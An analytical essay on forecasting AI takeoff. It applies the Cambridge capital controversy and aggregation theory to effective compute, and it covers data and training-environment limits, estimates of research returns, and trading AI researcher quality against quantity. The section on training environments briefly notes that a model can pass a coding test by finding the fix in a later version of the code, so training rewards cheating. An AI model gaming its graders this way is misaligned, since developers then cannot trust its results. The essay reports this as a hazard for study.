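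In 1962 Samuelson tried to show that a model with many different machines could behave as if it had a single K. He later realised that his assumption that all industries use capital and labour in the same proportions had reduced the model to one good. In 1966 he conceded that reswitching may be normal in theory once there is more than one good, and that the simple story about capital and interest "cannot be universally valid". Naked Capitalism's *The Cambridge Capital Controversy, or Why Microeconomics is All Wet* (2016) recounts that he also gave up a theorem, associated with him and his students, that had ruled out reswitching, and thanked his critics. He did not concede that reswitching is common in real economies, and the English side had little evidence that it was. They thought how common it was irrelevant, because they were attacking the logic of the theory.

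Aggregate production functions fell out of favour, then returned in the 1980s with growth theory such as Romer's. Cohen and Harcourt remark that the new theorists mostly wrote as if the controversy had never happened.

### When an aggregate exists

Prices are one way to choose the weights in a total. In 1947 Wassily Leontief had asked whether any choice of weights could work. Suppose output depends on labour L, looms K₁ and lorries K₂. An aggregate exists if some function J can combine looms and lorries into one number that, together with labour, is enough to determine output:

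F(L, K₁, K₂) = G(L, J(K₁, K₂))

Leontief's condition is that the rate at which lorries can replace looms without changing output must not depend on the amount of labour. If one lorry replaces two looms whether there are ten workers or a hundred, a lorry can count as two looms. If it replaces two looms when there are ten workers but five when there are a hundred, no J can work, because the rate depends on labour, which J leaves out.

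Franklin Fisher studied the harder problem of adding up capital across firms. He assumed that each firm has constant returns to scale and that workers move between firms until an extra hour of work adds the same output everywhere. Under these assumptions, he found that a single total for capital exists only if the firms' techniques are identical apart from a multiplier on capital. For example, if a new loom with two workers does exactly what two old looms with two workers do, then ten old looms and ten new ones count as 30 old looms. If the new loom needs only one worker to do this, no such total exists.

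*The Aggregate Production Function* (Felipe and McCombie, 2025) cites Fisher's summary of this work. Fisher says aggregates are unlikely to exist without constant returns. Even with constant returns, the conditions are so strict that he called the existence of aggregates "a non-event", and this applies to total labour and total output as well as to capital. *Aggregation in Production Functions* (Felipe and Fisher, 2003), a survey of the theory, describes the problems as insurmountable.

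In a chapter on capital aggregation, Brown lists several other sets of conditions. One, from John Hicks, is that the relative prices of a group of goods never change, which lets economists treat the group as one good.

### What carries over to software

Effective compute has the form that Fisher's condition requires, because software multiplies compute. If every AI company's software did nothing else, a forecaster could add up the companies' effective compute. But the condition also requires constant returns, and training doesn't have them, since one run with ten times the compute gives a more capable model than ten separate runs. The total could still be useful for counting how many copies of similar models the industry can run, but it is a poor guide to how good the best model is.

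Leontief's condition also applies to software. Improvements can be combined into a single A only if the rate at which one can replace another does not depend on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of switching from LSTMs to Transformers grows with compute, which breaks this condition. Suppose an improvement in data handling were worth a factor of 10 at every scale. It would be worth more than the switch to Transformers in small runs but less in large ones, so no fixed weights could rank the two correctly at every scale.

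Sraffa's circularity mostly does not carry over to software efficiency. Comparing a loom with a lorry as capital requires prices, which depend on the rate of profit, but researchers can compare two methods directly by counting the FLOP each takes to reach the same performance.

Software also differs from capital because it can be copied. A company can use a new optimiser in every training run at once, at almost no cost, whereas a loom can only be in one mill at a time. Within a company, nobody needs to add up the optimisers in different departments, so much of Fisher's problem disappears. But software components also lack useful prices. Economists can weight a machine by its rental price, but a free copy of an optimiser has a price of zero however valuable the optimiser is.

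The share of compute that each part of training uses can, however, substitute for prices. Whether those shares stay stable depends on how the parts combine. EfficientNet's gain over AlexNet came from fewer passes through the photographs and less compute per pass. These two improvements multiply, so each is worth the same factor whichever comes first. In other cases the compute for each part adds, as when a reasoning model needs both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and reducing the compute for one leaves the compute for the other unchanged.

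FLOP counts also miss some improvements. If better kernels let the same chips do twice as many operations per hour, training takes half as long but needs the same number of FLOP. A forecaster has to either count the gain as physical compute or measure efficiency in chip-hours.

### Two components

Cunningham and colleagues model the case of added costs with two necessary processes whose efficiencies are A₁ and A₂:

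1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here 1/A₁ is the compute the first process needs, 1/A₂ is the compute the second needs, and 1/A is the total. Suppose A₁ is the efficiency of pretraining, A₂ is the efficiency of reinforcement learning, and both start at 1. Each stage needs 1 unit of compute, so the total is 2 and A is 0.5.

Suppose researchers make reinforcement learning ten times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 2 to 1.1, so A rises by a factor of 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82. If they then make pretraining ten times as efficient, the compute needed falls from 1.1 to 0.2, and A rises 5.5-fold. In the other order, the pretraining gain counts as 1.82-fold and the reinforcement learning gain as 5.5-fold, though the total gain is still tenfold.

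An aggregate A exists in this model because the exchange rate between A₁ and A₂ doesn't depend on how much compute the developer has, which satisfies Leontief's condition. That isn't enough for a takeoff model, because Jones's equation also assumes that the level of A and research effort together determine how fast A grows, which isn't true here. A equals 1 when A₁ and A₂ are both 2, and also when A₁ is 1.1 and A₂ is 11, but doubling the efficiency of reinforcement learning (A₂) raises A by 33% in the first case and by 5% in the second.

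The order of discoveries can also distort an estimate of r, the returns to research. If both tenfold gains took the same amount of work, the first yielded 0.86 doublings of A and the second 2.46. Measuring only the first period would therefore make research look about a third as productive as measuring only the second.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others. They expect it to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making a model run faster or getting more out of a finished model, and less with designing architectures, where a proper test takes many resources. Progress may then come in what they call *growth spurts*, periods of acceleration that end on their own.

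In the two-component model, if AI improves only reinforcement learning, the total cost can't fall below the cost of pretraining, however good reinforcement learning becomes. Starting from A₁ = A₂ = 1, A can't more than double.

A spurt can be larger if the part that AI improves starts out using most of the compute. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 90% of it and AI does all the research on making it cheaper. Suppose also that the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, and that the growth rate of A₂ is proportional to that number divided by the square root of A₂, because ideas get harder to find. If there were only one component, this would be a case of r = 2, and progress would accelerate for ever. With two, the growth rate of A rises only while reinforcement learning uses more than 75% of the compute:

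| Growth of A so far | Reinforcement learning's share of compute | Growth rate of A, compared with the start | The same with a single component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5-fold | 75% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 9-fold | 10% | 0.1 | 3 |

A forecaster who observed only the first 2.5-fold gain would see growth speeding up and might expect that to continue. By the time A has grown ninefold, close to its tenfold limit, growth has fallen to a tenth of its starting rate.

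The second reason Cunningham and colleagues give for a spurt to end is that some components have low natural ceilings. A kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two, while other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude.

Historical data might not show any of this. If human researchers improved all the components at about the same pace, the compute shares stayed the same, and A behaved like a single quantity for much the same reason that Hicks's goods do when their relative prices are fixed. For example, if A₁ and A₂ both tripled every year, so did A. The data would then look the same whether costs add or multiply, and the difference would appear only when AI improves one component much faster than the others.

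As pretraining becomes the main cost, each improvement to it is worth more, so a company may also move researchers and AI systems to it. In that case, the spurt ends only if AI is poor at pretraining research. A model that lets researchers move between components would therefore predict longer spurts than the example does, but it would need an estimate of AI's skill at each kind of research.

### Approximations and index numbers

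Solow agreed as early as 1956 that K exists in a strict sense only in very special cases. In his 1957 paper he called the aggregate production function only slightly less legitimate than other aggregates that economists use freely, and argued that macroeconomics cannot do without such aggregates. Cohen and Harcourt describe his reasoning as an "as if" assumption, in which a simple model can provide orders of magnitude for the main parameters if the data look as though the model had generated them. The economist Mark Blaug mocked the English critics for being ready to abandon the whole approach over a minor defect.

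This defence also applies to software efficiency. A forecaster who wants to know roughly how much less compute it will take to train a given model next year can extrapolate A without settling whether A is a real quantity.

However, a good fit to past data is weaker evidence than it seems. Fisher showed that as long as the shares of income going to labour and capital stay constant, the most common aggregate production function fits well even when no true aggregate exists. Felipe and McCombie argue that such fits arise because the value of output equals wages plus profits by definition, and rearranging that identity gives an equation that looks like a production function. Likewise, when researchers calculate A as whatever part of an AI improvement compute doesn't explain, A times compute will fit any data.

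Economists have more careful ways to build an aggregate, such as a *chained index*, which weights each component's growth by its share of the total and updates the shares at every step. In the two-component model, the growth rate of A is the average of the growth rates of A₁ and A₂, weighted by the compute that each process uses. If the shares start equal and are not updated, a tenfold gain in A₂ appears to raise A by a factor of 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2. Splitting the gain into two equal proportional steps and updating the shares in between gives 2.3. Ten steps give 1.9, close to the true 1.82.

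Chaining measures the past well if someone has recorded the shares, but it doesn't solve the forecasting problem, because nobody knows the future shares. If Leontief's condition fails, a chained index can also give different totals for the same start and end points, depending on the route between them. Scale-dependent methods can cause this, because the same change of method helps a lab more if it has already added chips.

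*Hulten's theorem*, published by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978, gives the weights for combining productivity improvements across an economy. In an efficient economy, a 1% improvement in one industry's productivity raises total productivity by 1% times the ratio of that industry's sales to GDP. A forecaster needs to know only the industry's size, not how it is connected to other industries. By the same reasoning, a 1% improvement in a process that uses half of a training run's compute raises A by 0.5%.

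The theorem holds only for small changes. The table compares its weights, held fixed at one half, with the exact result when A₁ stays at 1:

| Gain in A₂ | Gain in A with a fixed weight of one half | Exact gain in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 2-fold | 1.41-fold | 1.33-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 2.0-fold |

For gains of 10%, the error from using fixed weights is negligible next to the other uncertainties in measuring software progress. For a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, the error is a factor of 16, and takeoff models routinely cover gains that large. Fixed weights would be right for gains of any size if the improvements multiplied, as in the EfficientNet case. The error comes from how the costs combine, which can't be inferred from today's shares.

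### One number for research effort

Modelers also have to combine the inputs on the other side of Jones's equation. AI research uses human researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues combine the three into one index of research effort, R.

Prices can provide the weights here. Suppose a company minimises the cost of its research. If an extra dollar of chips produced more research than an extra dollar of salaries, the company could move money from salaries to chips and do the same research for less. So at the minimum cost, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research. If doubling all inputs also doubles R, the elasticity of R with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending. The assumption about doubling loses no generality, because R has no natural unit and the exponent λ can account for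 any diminishing returns.

For example, suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on people, 60% on experiment compute and 10% on AI researchers. If these inputs grow by 2%, 5% and 20% in one month, R grows by 0.6 + 3 + 2 = 5.6%. Robinson's objection to valuing machines at market prices has less force here, since the model takes chip prices as given and doesn't use R to explain the interest rate.

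The method depends on how well companies choose what to spend on. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company doesn't minimise costs, its spending still shows how much it believes each input is worth. Chip shortages are another problem, because a company that can't buy as many chips as it wants will spend less on them than their value to its research would justify.

The index also relies on a version of Leontief's condition, which requires that the rate at which people can replace chips in research doesn't depend on the level of A. Cunningham and colleagues state this as the assumption that all inputs interact with past progress in the same way, which lets them use historical data on human researchers to predict the effect of AI researchers. The condition would fail if more advanced methods needed larger experiments, because chips would then become more valuable relative to people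 as A rose. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows this way as training runs get larger.

There is little data on the shares. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, but found no figures for what companies spend on running AI researchers. The shares may also be changing quickly. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute used to run AI for its own coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. It must have started below 1%, so weights from the beginning of the year would have been badly wrong by the summer.

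The weights matter most in a software intelligence explosion, when the number of AI researchers grows enormously while the number of chips and people stays fixed. Suppose AI researchers now account for 10% of research spending and their number grows a thousandfold. If the share stays at 10%, R doubles, since 1,000^0.1 ≈ 2. If AI researchers take over work that people do now and the share climbs to 40%, R could rise 2-fold to 16-fold. If experiments become the bottleneck, the share falls and R less than doubles. Today's 10% share is consistent with all three outcomes.

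## Data, training environments and feedback

Effective compute counts chips and methods, but a training run also needs something to learn from. Leaving that out does no harm if developers always have enough of it, or can make more with compute. Whether they can depends on the material:

- *Human-generated data* is what people have written or recorded, above all text from the web.
- *Synthetic data* is text that AI models write for training.
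- *Reinforcement-learning environments* are settings in which a model can act, such as a copy of a shopping website, together with tasks and an automatic grader that scores each attempt.
- *Real-world feedback* is what happens when a person or an AI system tries something outside the computer, such as a laboratory experiment.

### Unlimited compute, limited text

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) gives a formula for pretraining loss in which the gap between a model's loss and the irreducible loss is at least 410.7/D^0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. This term is the error due to limited text, and a bigger model can't reduce it, however much compute its developer has.

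| Text available (tokens) | Smallest possible gap | Compute that gives the same gap when text is plentiful | Smallest gap, refitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 0.18 | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.085 |
| 1.5 × 10^13 (Meta's Llama 3) | 0.084 | 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.032 |
| 4 × 10^14 (a forecast of the usable web) | 0.033 | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 0.010 |

Under the original formula, no compute multiplier, however large, would let a developer with only Llama 3's text match a run that used 10^27 FLOP and plenty of text.

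Extra compute can substitute for extra text only up to a point, and at a worsening rate. Suppose a developer has divided its compute optimally between model size and text, and then runs out of new text. Matching the gain from a tenfold increase in compute with more text now takes 24 times the original compute. Matching a 30-fold increase takes about 900 times, and matching a 50-fold increase is impossible, however much text the developer started with. At the optimal division, limited text causes 55% of the error that scaling could remove, so a larger model can remove only the other 45%. A 50-fold increase in compute removes the same 45% when text grows with it.

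The size of the gap is much less certain than this limit. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula to 240 of the models because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and obtained 2,085/D^0.366 for the text error. The refit makes the gaps two to three and a half times smaller (last column of the table), but compute can still replace only a 56-fold increase. Every row is an extrapolation, because the experiments used at most 500 billion tokens. The formula may also underestimate the loss of huge models trained on little text. The five models with the fewest tokens per parameter had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, for unknown reasons, and the refit excluded them.

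### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that search engines index about 510 trillion tokens of web text, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judge that 10 to 40% of this, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on. Training on the same text several times has the same effect as having three to five times as much text, so the usable stock comes to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, developers would most likely use up the stock in 2028, and almost certainly by 2032, in training runs of around 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The stock would run out about a year earlier if they trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

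That compute figure assumes about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio holds even when counts of the same model's parameters differ by as much as 15%. Under the original formula, the optimal amount of text per parameter rises as models grow, and training would exhaust the stock of text at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

In 2026 Chan and colleagues still relied on this forecast when they wrote that internet data is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that hiring ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and social media posts would violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

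Tokens also differ in value. *Chinchilla Scaling* reports that one group of researchers found that developers with higher-quality text should use fewer tokens per parameter. So the rate at which compute replaces text depends on the quality of the developer's text.

### Whether better software saves text

A software intelligence explosion holds physical compute fixed, but its training runs could still need more text than today's. By Hoffmann's formula, this depends on the kind of software progress. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient. If the whole gain comes from better use of parameters, the best plan is to train a smaller model on 3.5 times as much text. If the whole gain comes from better use of text, the best plan needs 2.8 times less text. The amount of text needed stays the same if 55% of the doublings in efficiency come from better use of text (49% with the refitted formula).

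Economists would call progress of the second kind *data-augmenting*, because it acts as if the developer had more data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for the claim that most algorithmic progress is data-augmenting, which would imply that data won't become a bottleneck. Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between models in twelve pairs into its sources, and data efficiency accounted for 87 to 89% of software's contribution in every pair. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, data efficiency explained 16.8% of the total improvement, and parameter efficiency 2.1%.

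This is weak evidence, because neither rate in the same fit was distinguishable from zero. Two of the same researchers had earlier found the opposite for image recognition, where most progress saved compute rather than data. Ho and colleagues also can't tell whether models learned more from the same text or developers gave them better text, since filtering out more junk also raises data efficiency.

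The distinction between selecting better text and learning more from it matters because selection has less room to improve. Villalobos and colleagues expect only modest gains from selection, but think that total gains in data efficiency might be fast enough to make up for exhausted stocks of text. That would require the effective amount of text to keep growing 2.4-fold a year, so nearly nine tenths of the 2.7-fold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency would have to come from the data side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, is less sure. He finds two limitations of current methods especially plausible, one of them data efficiency, and would not be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small part of the distance to human level.

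Better data can also distort estimates of r, the returns to research. Suppose r is estimated at 1.25, but a third of the measured progress came from cleaner or more expert data that companies bought, and the estimate of research effort leaves out the people who produced it. Without that third, r is 0.83. That lower value would apply to a feedback loop run by AI researchers unless they could improve the data as well as people had. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input to capability and cite Millidge, among others, on the possibility that a lack of high-quality data limits capability. Chan and colleagues instead count better synthetic data and training environments as software advances, which AI researchers could produce.

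### What synthetic data costs in compute

Of these inputs, synthetic data comes closest to being measurable in compute. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token. A third of that is the forward pass, in which the model predicts the token, and the rest is the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. Generating a token takes roughly one forward pass, or 2N FLOP. So if a model generated all the training text for a successor of the same size, this would add about a third to the compute needed to train the successor.

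Generating training text takes more compute if most of it is bad. If one attempt in ten is good enough to keep, generation takes 20N FLOP per token kept, more than three times the compute needed to train on it. If one in fifty is, it takes 100N. These figures also assume that identifying the good attempts takes almost no compute or labour. That is reasonable when a proof checker or a set of software tests can do it, but judging an essay on foreign policy takes an expert's time, which more chips don't reduce.

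In the evidence that Villalobos and colleagues review, synthetic data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where programs can check the results. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Results elsewhere are mixed. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can produce text that is increasingly uniform and unlike human writing, although mixing in human data helps. Models already produce plenty of text. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote about 100 billion words a day, which over a year comes close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl, the archive behind most open training sets.

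### Environments as an input

Reinforcement learning for reasoning needs tasks instead of text. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for a 2026 FAQ published by Epoch AI. In one typical task, the environment is a codebase with a failing test, and the grader runs the tests to check whether the model fixed the bug. In another, the environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the model's table with a reference answer.

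Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 to make, and a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so making the task typically adds 8 to 83% to that cost. In total, developers still spend much less on environments than on compute. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 was about $19 billion.

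Weighting inputs by their share of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues do for research effort, would give environments a small weight. That weight would understate the value of good tasks, just as spending shares understate the value of chips in short supply. The interviewees thought the main difficulty was keeping quality high while making more tasks, and one founder said this was the only limit on their company's revenue. Bad tasks also waste developers' compute. For instance, a model may pass a test by finding the fix in a later version of the code, and training then rewards it for cheating.

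Tasks also become less useful as a model improves. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same task and favours the better ones, so a model learns nothing from a task that it always solves or always fails. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70%. A more capable model therefore needs new, harder tasks, and in a feedback loop the stock of useful environments shrinks with each improvement unless someone replaces them at the same pace.

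AI systems might build training environments, since they already write a good deal of code and an environment is mostly code. However, one researcher complained that people were using AI to build buggy copies of websites, and that many of the resulting environments were useless.

### Fast and slow feedback

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* currently implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. If software progress became ten times faster, data would have to improve ten times faster too. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, thinks data could hold progress back more or less than this. He guesses that modelling data explicitly would lengthen forecasts a little, at least where developers can't rely fully on synthetic data. This and the possibility of unknown flaws in the model were his two main reasons for moving his own median date for fully automated coding from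 the model's late 2030 to mid-2032.

The assumption is more plausible in some fields than in others, and Chan and colleagues expect the data constraint to vary substantially between them. In mathematics and coding, models can make their own attempts and quickly learn whether they succeeded. In biology, progress may depend on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Human examples also become less useful, because people may struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably need to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it.

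Hoffmann's formula can illustrate how much progress might differ between two fields. Suppose, as a simplification, that it applies to each field separately and that both start from the best balance of compute and data. In the first field, useful data grows with compute because programs can check synthetic attempts, while in the second it stays fixed. After compute has grown 100-fold, the gap between the loss and the formula's minimum loss is 49% of its original size in the first field and 64% in the second. After 10,000-fold growth, the figures are 24% and 57%. Effective compute has grown equally in both fields, so it no longer describes progress in both.

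The gap between fields would matter less if skills learned in one carried over to the other. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that an acceleration would cover tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, and leave progress very uneven. They say it could eventually spread to harder tasks.

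Chan and colleagues count AI research among the favourable cases, because AI agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress. The advantage is smaller for new architectures, which are expensive to test properly. Even in ordinary coding, one researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions can pass the same tests although some are much better engineered than others.

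## Cheaper AI researchers and better AI researchers

An AI company with a fixed stock of chips can increase its AI research labour in two ways. If it improves inference efficiency, the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. If it improves training efficiency, the same training compute produces a more able one. Research labour is usually assumed to grow in proportion to software efficiency. This fits extra copies, but applying it to more able researchers requires knowing how many extra copies a gain in ability is worth, and whether progress accelerates can depend on that number.

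### More copies

Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies of an AI researcher could work at once. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's systems.

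If the company halves the compute needed per token, the same chips can run 40 million researchers, each as good as before. Ord treats this kind of growth, a labour explosion, as a lower bound on an intelligence explosion.

The bound depends on the model's other assumptions. Equating AI labour with compute times efficiency leaves out human researchers, as Ord notes, so the model assumes AI can already do all the research. If some tasks still need people, or if there is too little compute for experiments, progress could be slower than the efficiency model predicts, however intelligent the AI becomes.

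### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r, the returns to research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. They drew heavily on work published in 2024 by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. In 2025 Ho and Parker Whitfill produced new estimates for three subfields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published in each.

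| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

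Most of the ranges include 1. The vision and language estimates also measure training efficiency rather than inference efficiency, and Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns on the two are.

Davidson and Houlden deal with the mismatch by measuring software in copies. An improvement counts as one doubling if it speeds up AI research as much as twice as many copies would. They start from an estimate for computer vision and adjust it in five steps:

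| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision, from Erdil and his co-authors | 1.4 |
| Better training produces more capable models (×2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training techniques add further gains (×1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits (−0.5) | 1.2 |

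The factor 9/16 is the ratio of two estimated doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI estimated 9 months. Hernandez and Brown estimated 16 months, but they held accuracy at AlexNet's level, so their estimate depended less on growing hardware.

The factor of 2 for capability converts gains in the quality of AI researchers into equivalent gains in their number. Davidson and Houlden base it on toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Later steps scale with this factor, so leaving it out would halve the final value to 0.6. Their median forecast of accelerating progress therefore depends on the claim that a better-trained model is worth more than extra copies. They say their model represents capability as an abstract scalar for how good the AI is at AI research.

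They put a 60% chance on progress accelerating after full automation, but the acceleration is slight in their median case. Their r falls with each doubling of software and reaches zero at an assumed limit, 44 doublings away at the median. It drops below 1 after about seven doublings, by which time progress has sped up by only about 16%. Most of the speedup in their median case comes at the start, when the sudden arrival of many AI researchers makes software progress eight times as fast.

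### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation runs:

1. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
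2. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency.
4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The result depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones, Ord and Tadepalli all assume that λ is at most 1. The table keeps r at 1.39 and changes λ:

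| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 72 months |

The last row uses Davidson and Houlden's median for how strongly progress responds to extra AI labour when experiment compute is fixed. But all four rows start from today's pace and leave out the jump in the workforce when automation arrives. If that jump made progress eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, most of the tenfold speed-up would happen immediately.

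The calculation also assumes that a system trained with twice the effective compute does the work of two of its predecessors, a linear relationship that Chan and colleagues themselves question.

### Trading quality for quantity

One way to avoid comparing researchers of different ability is to use the whole gain in training efficiency to make copies of the same ability take less compute to run. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied this tradeoff between training and inference compute. Their work is the source of Tadepalli's figure of one to two orders of magnitude of training compute for each order of magnitude of inference compute saved. If inference efficiency grows as effective training compute to the power γ, this figure puts γ between 0.5 and 1.

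MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) derive the lower value separately in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, it is best to split extra compute roughly evenly between a larger model and more training text. A model with half the parameters therefore takes half as much compute to run and a quarter as much to train. A fourfold gain in training efficiency thus yields a twofold gain in inference efficiency, so γ is 0.5.

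Progress accelerates if r, multiplied by the doublings of AI labour that one doubling of training efficiency is worth, exceeds 1:

| Value of one doubling of training efficiency | Computer vision (r = 1.26) | Language models (r = 1.89) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling of labour (cheaper copies, γ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| One doubling (the linear assumption, or γ = 1) | 1.26 | 1.89 |
| Two doublings (Davidson and Houlden) | 2.5 | 3.8 |

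With γ at 0.5, even the estimate for language models is just under 1, and a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 would put it at 0.28 to 0.57. So if companies use training gains only to reduce the compute each copy needs, the published estimates of r mostly do not support an explosion. They do support one if better-trained systems are worth at least as much as the linear assumption implies.

Companies can also trade in the other direction, running fewer copies and giving each more compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Villalobos and Atkinson's finding that each technique cuts the compute needed for either training or inference about tenfold, but raises the compute needed for the other somewhat more than tenfold. A company with a million copies could thus run somewhat fewer than 100,000, each as good as a model trained with ten times the compute. But each technique allows only about a tenfold trade, so this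 does not show that enough copies of a weak model could match a model trained with a million times the compute.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the exchange to forecast total AI research effort. They calculate that effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, because physical compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. They assume that inference efficiency grows about as fast, at tenfold a year, and multiply this by 2.5-fold growth in the chips available for inference. The number of AI researchers of fixed ability could then grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

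Their footnote suggests a lower figure. With γ at 0.5, a tenfold gain in training gives a 3.2-fold gain in inference, and 3.2 × 2.5 is about 8-fold growth a year. They support the higher rate with falling prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and within three years a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. But part of that fall comes from hardware and pricing, and when Gundlach and his co-authors excluded hardware, their estimate was also 3.2-fold a year.

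If physical compute is fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion, only the 3-fold algorithmic gain remains from MacAskill and Moorhouse's factors. The number of copies then grows 3-fold if γ is 1 and 1.7-fold if γ is 0.5. Either rate is far above the growth of human research, at least until ideas become harder to find.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold is probably too low, because companies could also use the gains to make AI researchers smarter. They point out that human researchers differ little in brain size or years of education, yet in some fields the best can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers. They also cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. The game is some evidence that adding more people does not make up for lower skill,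 although voting may be a poor way to combine the efforts of many players.

Ryan Greenblatt, whom Davidson and Houlden quote, guesses that a million-fold increase in effective compute might bring a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The growth in copies alone fits γ = 0.5, since the square root of a million is a thousand. The faster thinking and greater ability are additional benefits, and nobody has measured their value for research well.

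### First-year students and outstanding researchers

Tadepalli objects to the idea that more researchers can always make up for lower ability. If a single number could measure research labour, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same argument applies to copies of a mediocre AI.

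Chan and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that even a huge number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius. They list it as a reason r could be higher than existing estimates, since capability gains would then be worth more than the linear assumption implies. In Tadepalli's model, the same limit is an extra hurdle, because cheaper copies cannot make up for tasks that AI cannot do.

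He divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. He calls α *capability*. *Efficiency* is the research output that a unit of compute supplies on the tasks AI can do. With fixed chips, efficiency determines X, the supply of AI labour measured in human researchers, while L is the number of people. The company divides both among the tasks to get the most research R:

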